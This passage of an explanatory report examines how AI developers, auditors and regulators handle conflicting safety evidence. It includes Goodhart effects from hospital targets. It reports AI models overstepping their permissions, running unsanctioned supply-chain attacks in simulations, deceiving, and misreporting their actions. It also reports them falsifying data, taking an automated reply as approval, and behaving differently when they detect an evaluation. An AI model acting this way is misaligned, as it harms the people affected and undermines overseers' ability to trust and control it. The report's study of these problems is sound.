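Motivated argument is harder to deal with. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to continue, and they can often find a plausible reason to discount an unwelcome result. Suppose they argue that the auditor is too strict and reports serious problems in 30% of safe models, not 10%. With that figure, the probability of danger in the example falls from 23% to 9%. If the argument is written down, an outsider can at least check how often the auditor has reported serious problems in models that later proved safe.

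Companies can also involve people who have less reason to agree. OpenAI's proposal includes dissenting pre-mortems, in which people imagine the run has gone wrong and explain how it could have happened. But the managers with a veto all work for the company, and thezvi would ideally add the board and technical staff.

Outside assessors provide a stronger check if they can test the claims themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four groups, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test, for example, the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions,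 but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### Relying on judgement that outsiders can't examine

Even honest assessors may have too little to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, a claim that a model is "well aligned" doesn't specify which observations would prove it wrong. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control, and good benchmark scores may only show that a model learned in training to do well on those benchmarks.

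Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should focus less on verifying safety cases and more on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for creative ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists, who gain less from fast development, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge how well the investigators had done their job, which they can't do from a verdict on overall risk alone.

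Her criticism applies to a published probability as much as to a safety case. If a company announces only that its model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the public has to trust the company's judgement, just as it would with an unexplained assurance of safety. But her criticism doesn't apply to risk estimates or safety cases that come with their evidence. A precise safety case could help investigators decide which hypotheses to test.

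A company can't publish everything behind its risk estimate, but it can disclose the main assumptions so that readers can replace the ones they doubt and recalculate the risk. Cotra acknowledges that companies will need to protect trade secrets. She also acknowledges that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which she worked on, published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Details of how a model could help make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish.

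## How do developers decide when their own tests conflict?

Outsiders rarely see all the evidence behind a release decision, but three large developers publish the procedures they use to weigh it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all rely on capability thresholds. Each describes something a model could do that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

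None of the three companies uses a formula to combine its test results. The table shows what each does instead.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a closer look? | A model reaches a preset score on automated tests | Staff regularly compare models with written thresholds, without naming decisive tests in advance | A model reaches an "alert threshold", which may draw on tests, expert opinion or other information |
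| Can one result settle the matter? | A bad score doesn't do so automatically, but good scores can end the inquiry | No result does so automatically | A bad result leads to further analysis |
| Who weighs the evidence? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Internal experts, and outside ones as needed |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
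| What does the company undertake to disclose? | For major releases, the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for the decision | A Risk Report every three to six months, and separate analyses of much more capable models | It aims to tell governments about a material risk to public safety that it hasn't mitigated |

OpenAI's column describes version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

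### Where the rules leave room for judgement

OpenAI sets its automated test thresholds in advance, but they are only "indicative". If a model scores below all of them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. If a model scores above any of them, the Group can accept the result or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including how sound each test was. The Group will therefore probably re-examine a false alarm, but it may not re-examine a dangerous model that passes the automated tests.

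OpenAI has something close to a rule for conflicting tests of what a model can do. It treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. Suppose one team gets a model to complete 40% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack, and a more skilled team gets it to complete 70%. If both results are sound, the model can do at least 70%, and averaging them to 55% would understate its ability. This reasoning doesn't apply to how often a model misbehaves. If a model deceives users in 2% of one set of tasks and 12% of another, its rate in ordinary use could be below, between or above those figures.

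The Group also only advises. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members, can reject its recommendations and can make decisions without it.

Anthropic relies more on written argument, because it doesn't think it can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its experts draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must send the colleagues' comments to the board with the report, so the directors can see objections that the two officers rejected. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

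Google DeepMind leaves the most to judgement. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the capability that would make it dangerous. If the model still seems far from that point and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the threshold. This can be reasonable, since a threshold that triggers much too early is of little use. But it also means changing a limit after seeing the result that exceeded it, which setting limits in advance should prevent. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

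When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends a lot on whether the company has to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out, based on test results and expert assessments, that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated this doubt as a reason for caution. Anthropic (2026) faced a similar problem in February with Claude Opus 4.6 and an earlier threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. This is a good way to handle an uncertain result when the precaution takes little work, because the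 company can act without first settling whether the model crossed the threshold.

All three companies also let competitors' conduct affect their decisions. Google DeepMind may consider a release less risky if a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and conclude that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. At Anthropic, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors.

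The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit, since withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally capable one. But under these clauses, a company could withhold a model in March and release it in April with the same test results, because a competitor released a more dangerous one in between.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer may shelve a new model that improves on one measure but gets worse on others, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where it would carry out difficult tasks with little human help. The company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release.

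Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Wall Street Journal why the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes Jain's remark that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

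Other outlets relayed more details from the Journal's report on OpenAI's internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately.

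None of these accounts gives a test score or a numerical threshold, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set a limit before it saw the results.

Persistence and overstepping may be closely linked. A model that stops when it lacks access to a file will fail the task, while a more persistent one may look for another way to open the file. This link can mislead a company that relies on one score. Suppose an old model finishes 80 of 100 hard tasks and oversteps its permissions in 2 of them, while a new model finishes 95 and oversteps in 8. The old model finishes 78 tasks without overstepping and the new one 87. The new model would score higher on a headline metric that counted only those tasks, even though it oversteps four times as often. A gate that allowed overstepping on at most 3% of tasks would block it.

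OpenAI's decision had the effect of a gate, because the gains in persistence didn't make up for the failures on scope and reporting, but it isn't clear that the company applied a written one. Its Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staying within permissions and reporting honestly aren't among them, and matter under the framework mainly as evidence for safeguards. For example, if a model is dangerous enough at hacking, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model itself causing harm, and it can support its case for them with evidence that the model follows instructions and rarely deceives. Jain doesn't mention the framework in published comments, but refers to a particularly high bar for models that OpenAI releases to users, which may be a separate standard.

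Reports also differed on whether the decision was final. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) described it as a cancellation, while Mint called it a pause. OpenAI's own wording suggests a delay. On 18 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs "more time to meet our safety standards". It also said it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so a later model with the same faults might not get as close to release.

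### Anthropic's two measures of AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published two findings about how much its models were contributing to AI research. According to its index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. These findings are about different things, the share of work Claude led and the pace of progress, though the first may sound alarming and the second reassuring.

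The index measures who leads the work. The safety threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns what the work achieves, or whether the company still needs its researchers. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that either of these is true:

- **Substitution.** The company's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
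- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, and the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the increase. The normal rate is whichever is higher: the rate it would expect without significant AI help, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic's safety commitments depend only on this threshold, so a rise in the index doesn't trigger them by itself. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must get an outside review of any Risk Report from which it has removed important information. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

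Both findings can be true. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time, Claude now does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the original time, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would also have to help people do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, because the work Claude leads still takes time.

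Doubling the researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double progress, because progress also depends on computing power. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency with which it uses that power each year, for a ninefold gain. Two years of normal progress is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. If automation doubled only the rate at which efficiency improves, the gain in one year would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold. That equals a year and a half of normal progress, which is short of the threshold.

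Anthropic clarified this point in April. An earlier version of the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either that overall progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. The company said it meant a doubling of overall progress, which is probably harder to achieve. Two evaluators could have agreed on all the evidence and still disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold as first written.

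Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. If automation tripled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, OpenAI wouldn't have met its speed condition, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether tripling counts as "substantially accelerating".

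The acceleration threshold is well suited to detecting a large effect from automation, but may detect it late. A company needs time to tell a lasting change in the rate of progress from a few good months, and by then its models may already be doing much of the work on their successors. The index could give an earlier warning. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and one candidate would be a specified share of work led by Claude. Anthropic would first have to define "leads" precisely, because otherwise it could stay below the limit by nominally putting employees in charge of more projects.

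### Discretion or rules fixed in advance?

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports leaving companies some discretion. The model's reported faults were outside the framework's three tracked categories, so a company that considered only the capability thresholds might have released it. People who write rules in advance can cover only the dangers they think of. A fixed rule can also produce a poor result when a test doesn't work properly, as METR's usual rule did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on too many tasks for METR to estimate its time horizon reliably.

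Anthropic found that precise rules could also cause smaller problems. In a 2024 review of its first policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. In one area, it also hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy described, because its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies. But it could identify the lapses only because the policy set precise requirements, such as a testing deadline, instead of requiring tests "as appropriate".

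Discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to tell good judgement from luck or commercial pressure. They know OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't know whether the company had released earlier models with similar results. A published limit on overstepping would let them judge each decision by the same standard.

However, companies can change their rules. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making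 important decisions.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, takes a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better, on balance, than commitments that a company won't follow. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI is right to prefer honesty, but thezvi's objection shows the limits of any voluntary rule, because a company can withdraw it just when following it becomes expensive.

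How much discretion a company should have depends partly on whether it can overrule failed tests or passed ones. Suppose a company tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and its test fails 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. If managers can overrule a failure, they might correctly release 7 of those 9 safe models but also release 2 of the 8 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile on average only if the loss from releasing a dangerous model is less than 3.5 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. If managers can overrule a pass, they might catch 1 of the 2 dangerous models that the test missed but also withhold 4 of the 81 safe ones that passed. That is worthwhile on average only if the loss is more than 4 times the benefit.

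These figures are invented, but severe harms can be thousands of times greater than the benefit of releasing one model a few months earlier. For such harms, it makes sense to set the limit in advance, let managers withhold a model that passes, and make it much harder for them to release one that fails. Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve decisions that depend heavily on competitors' conduct, which is a step in this direction. A company could require the same approval, with a public explanation, whenever its leaders want to release a model that failed a test.

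## What happens when an outside audit contradicts the developer?

A developer that receives an adverse audit can fix the problem, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. Few laws require a particular response, so the outcome usually depends on how much weight the developer gives the auditor's evidence.

### Audits of models, safeguards and compliance

How far an audit can answer another result depends on what the auditor examined.

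| What the auditor examines | A typical question | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Does it attack systems that nobody asked it to touch? | Whether the next version will |
| The safeguards | Do the filters stop such attacks? | What happens if someone steals the model or gets round the filters |
| The developer's compliance | Did the company run the tests it promised? | Whether the model is safe |

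A developer can't use a clean compliance audit to rebut an adverse test of its model. Suppose a company's policy requires two weeks of red-teaming before each release, and a compliance auditor confirms from the records that it took place. Another auditor then finds that the model reads users' private files without permission. The compliance report gives the company no reason to doubt this finding, since both auditors can be right. Together, the two reports suggest that the policy requires the wrong tests.

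A clean audit of the safeguards is a better answer, because a filter can stop what a model attempts. But this holds only if the auditor tested the safeguards against the same behaviour. A filter that blocks users' requests for malware may not stop an agent that starts an attack on its own.

Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments focus on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, but much less on how companies manage risk. One exception is METR's review of Anthropic's report assessing the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess them, so even a thorough audit may describe a product that customers no longer use.

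### How much weight an audit deserves

Internal tests often have a large advantage over outside audits because the developer holds the data, logs and models that auditors need. As a result, frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether internal safeguards are adequate.

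More documents won't necessarily solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

Outside evaluators also have little time. NPR reports that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. This should count mainly against clean results, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. A failure that the test does find still counts, so a developer can't dismiss an adverse audit just because it was rushed, unless the rush led to mistakes in the set-up or the scoring.

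Evaluations vary in how independent they are of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluations by the developer itself, by contractors and by independent third parties. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. It found that 68% were internal, and that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate them.

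An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but NPR quotes its disclosure that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for the first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools.

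An auditor that wants to keep a developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, so readers should give its approval less weight and its criticism more. The opposite applies to an evaluator that attracts donations or publicity through alarming findings.

Embedding auditors in a company improves their access but may make them less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could reduce this risk by having embedded auditors gather the evidence and a separate team, based elsewhere, judge it.

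Realism is hard to achieve because a realistic test of a dangerous ability can be dangerous. The UK's AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its exercises, in which it ran seven models on two simulated networks. A full simulation is safer, but the model may detect it.

Models may also behave differently depending on who is testing them. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. If this also happens in safety tests, a developer's own staff may see slightly better behaviour than its customers do.

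Finally, readers need to know whether the auditor was free to publish. Suppose ten auditors examine a company's models, four find serious problems, and the company stops three of those four from publishing. The public will see one adverse report out of seven instead of four out of ten, even if every published report is honest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting companies redact sensitive or proprietary information but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and OpenAI later accepted a similar rule. Edwards expects redactions to remain "a political and commercial question". An auditor can partly guard against this by publishing how much the developer removed and the reason it gave.

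### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI and OpenAI published results about the same model, GPT-6 Astra, that seem to conflict. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment, so it gave the model very difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything, including the internet, so Astra couldn't harm any real system.

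AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5.

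OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. The table compares some of OpenAI's results with AISI's, and lower is better throughout.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
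| Tried to get round a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work | OpenAI | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated internal coding work | OpenAI | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Completed an attack on outside software | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Cyber safeguards can't explain why the order of the models reversed, since OpenAI also ran the planted-target test without them. But OpenAI's test offered the model an easier target close to the one it had been given, while AISI's offered it a route through the internet, and a model might take one and not the other. OpenAI acknowledges that its test involved only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. Skill may also explain part of the gap in AISI's results, because a model has to be capable as well as willing to complete such an attack.

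The individual results are therefore compatible, but AISI's finding contradicts OpenAI's general claim that Astra stays within its scope better than Sol. Astra did so in OpenAI's tests, which cover a wider range of work, but did much worse in a situation where overstepping could harm many people. An average over all five rows would have hidden this.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference in AISI's pre-release testing, according to other figures OpenAI reports. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The phrase "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline seems to fit only the rare attacks that followed the stricter instructions. Even 0.4% could matter for a widely used model, but a developer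 can greatly reduce the risk by stating the limits clearly.

The 12% and 29.2% figures shouldn't be treated as two measurements of one rate. The 12% figure (60 out of 499) has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%, so its sampling error doesn't explain the gap. Comparing the two would require checking that both use the same scenarios, model version and definition of an attack.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, according to Help Net Security. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But a model that acts on the belief that its surroundings are simulated will sometimes be mistaken. In earlier incidents, according to the system card, models from other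 developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then overstepped their limits.

The same problem weakens the reassuring results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at the highest. Given this level of awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer raised a similar concern, that Astra might be behaving well to pass OpenAI's tests.

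Astra was also more cautious than its predecessors in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra first.

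These results don't measure how often customers would see such attacks, because OpenAI released Astra with its safeguards on. Estimating that rate requires knowing what share of the attempts the safeguards stop. If they stopped 90%, then 29.2% would fall to 2.9%, and if they stopped 99%, it would fall to 0.3%. AISI noted that isolating and monitoring the model may also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned actions whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

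AISI's finding is thus a strong reason not to run Astra without safeguards, and a weaker reason to withhold the version with them. OpenAI was right to include AISI's results in the system card, since readers could see the contrary evidence on the day of release. But those results came after seven sections of mostly favourable ones, and AISI's own post came out 25 days after the release.

### How often developers respond in public

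*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can do their job only if they are rigorous and companies take them into account when making decisions. Outsiders can rarely observe those decisions, but they can look for a public response. Stephen Casper and three colleagues did this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026. They narrowed down the evidence in stages:

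1. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They classified 211 findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.
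3. They identified 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk, which they had defined beforehand.
4. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of these. It had to be a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it in public and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Of the 179 significant findings, 154 (86%) had no such response, and 25 did.

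Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems, because a company that fixed a flaw privately, or announced the fix without crediting the auditor, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 problems that had no documented response, the share they left alone would be 43%. The study can't show whether the real figure is close to 86% or far below it. A documented response also doesn't prove that the problem went away, because a new safeguard may not work.

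GPT-6 Astra shows how strict the definition is. The case isn't among the 211 because AISI published its post after the study's period ended. Under the study's rules, OpenAI's new monitoring might not count as a response to AISI, even though it could protect people just as well as monitoring prompted by AISI, because OpenAI attributes it in the system card to its own experience of using Astra internally.

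Using developers' own frameworks to identify hazards makes the results harder for those developers to dismiss, but it could miss dangers that the frameworks don't mention.

The study is better evidence about accountability than about safety. An auditor who doesn't know whether a company has changed anything can't retest the change, and a buyer can't tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one. Attackers could use the details of a flaw, so companies sometimes have good reason to keep those details secret. But a company could still announce that it had acted on a particular report and let the report's writers confirm the fix in private.

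The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms, modelled on those industries, for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes. A modest version would require a developer to answer every significant finding by a fixed date, either accepting it and describing a remedy or rejecting it and giving reasons.

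### Who can make a developer act?

Governments have seldom turned an adverse finding into an obligation. The Belfer study found a documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. They must also hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with these requirements. Because the audit concerns compliance, a developer could pass it in the same month that AISI, for example, found serious faults in its newest model, and passing would not refute that finding.

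The EU has stronger powers over the models themselves. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk. The Commission can then request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. An adverse audit by a private group doesn't automatically trigger any of this, though it could persuade the panel or the Commission to investigate. NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

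OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge could lead to more audits, but the commitments are voluntary, so an auditor has no power under the accord to stop a release.

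Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that only laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be would change this. Such a law would help most with access and time, which evaluators now negotiate with the companies they assess. It would also need to specify what happens after an adverse result, because a developer could give an auditor everything it asked for and then release the model unchanged.

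## How does the chosen metric change what developers do?

If a law or company policy makes release depend on a safety score, developers will work to raise that score. Some of this work will make models safer, some may take time away from problems the score doesn't cover, and some may raise the score without changing anything else. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from schools, hospitals and ordinary employment, but researchers have begun to find some of them in AI.

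### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides limited effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity or improving pupils' writing.

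A safety team at an AI company could face the same choice. Suppose it has to train a model both to refuse harmful requests, which a benchmark measures, and to stay within its permissions, which nobody measures. The table uses invented figures to show how the team might respond to a bonus for the refusal score. The value of the work is the weeks spent on one task multiplied by the weeks spent on the other, because a model that fails completely at either isn't safe.

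| Bonus | Weeks on refusals | Weeks on permissions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Large | 11 | 2 | 22 |

The small bonus works better than none, because the team puts in an extra week and takes little time away from its work on permissions. With the large bonus, the team works longest and probably gets the highest refusal score, but the model is the least safe of the three.

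In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employee receives a fixed wage plus a reward α for each unit of the measured result. If the employee doesn't mind risk and nobody can measure the second task, the best reward is

α = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is the effort lost on the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. In the table, *k* is 0.5, because every two extra weeks on refusals cost one week on permissions. When *k* is 1 and the tasks are equally valuable, the best reward is zero. But *k* can also be negative. If better training data helped with both refusals and permissions, a reward for refusals would improve both, and the employer should make it larger.

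The same reasoning may explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Suppose a builder finds an hour spent on speed exactly as tiring as an hour of careful work. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the effort away from care, so a fixed fee is best if the job is worthless without care.

This result depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That is plausible for a safety researcher who cares about the subject, but less so for a company whose competitors are about to release a product. For such a company, removing the reward for a safety score might just reduce safety work of every kind.

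Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have one team improve the refusal score and another, with no numerical target, look for failures that the score misses. But this would fail if managers moved people from the second team to the first whenever a release depended on the score.

### What hospital targets achieved

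England's health service tried strong rewards on a large scale from 2001, when the government began giving each hospital zero to three stars based on about 50 targets and indicators. It later rated other health services the same way. A few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, counted most. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, which makes them a useful comparison.

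*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found large improvements in the reported figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

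Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only 3 of 32 English services met it in 2000–01, before star ratings covered ambulances. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales had the same target and deadline but no star ratings, and its service still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

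Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors plotted how many calls had each response time and found suspicious jumps at eight minutes. They used the number of calls just under eight minutes to predict how many should fall between eight and nine, and often found far fewer. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Inspectors estimated that these corrections improved performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20%, so falsified times can't account for all of the gain. A bigger problem was that each service applied its own definition of a life-threatening call, and the share of calls in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

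Services also seemed to neglect what the ratings left out. Star ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one service reached 75% of them within eight minutes both before the ratings and in 2004–05. At one hospital, staff met the waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

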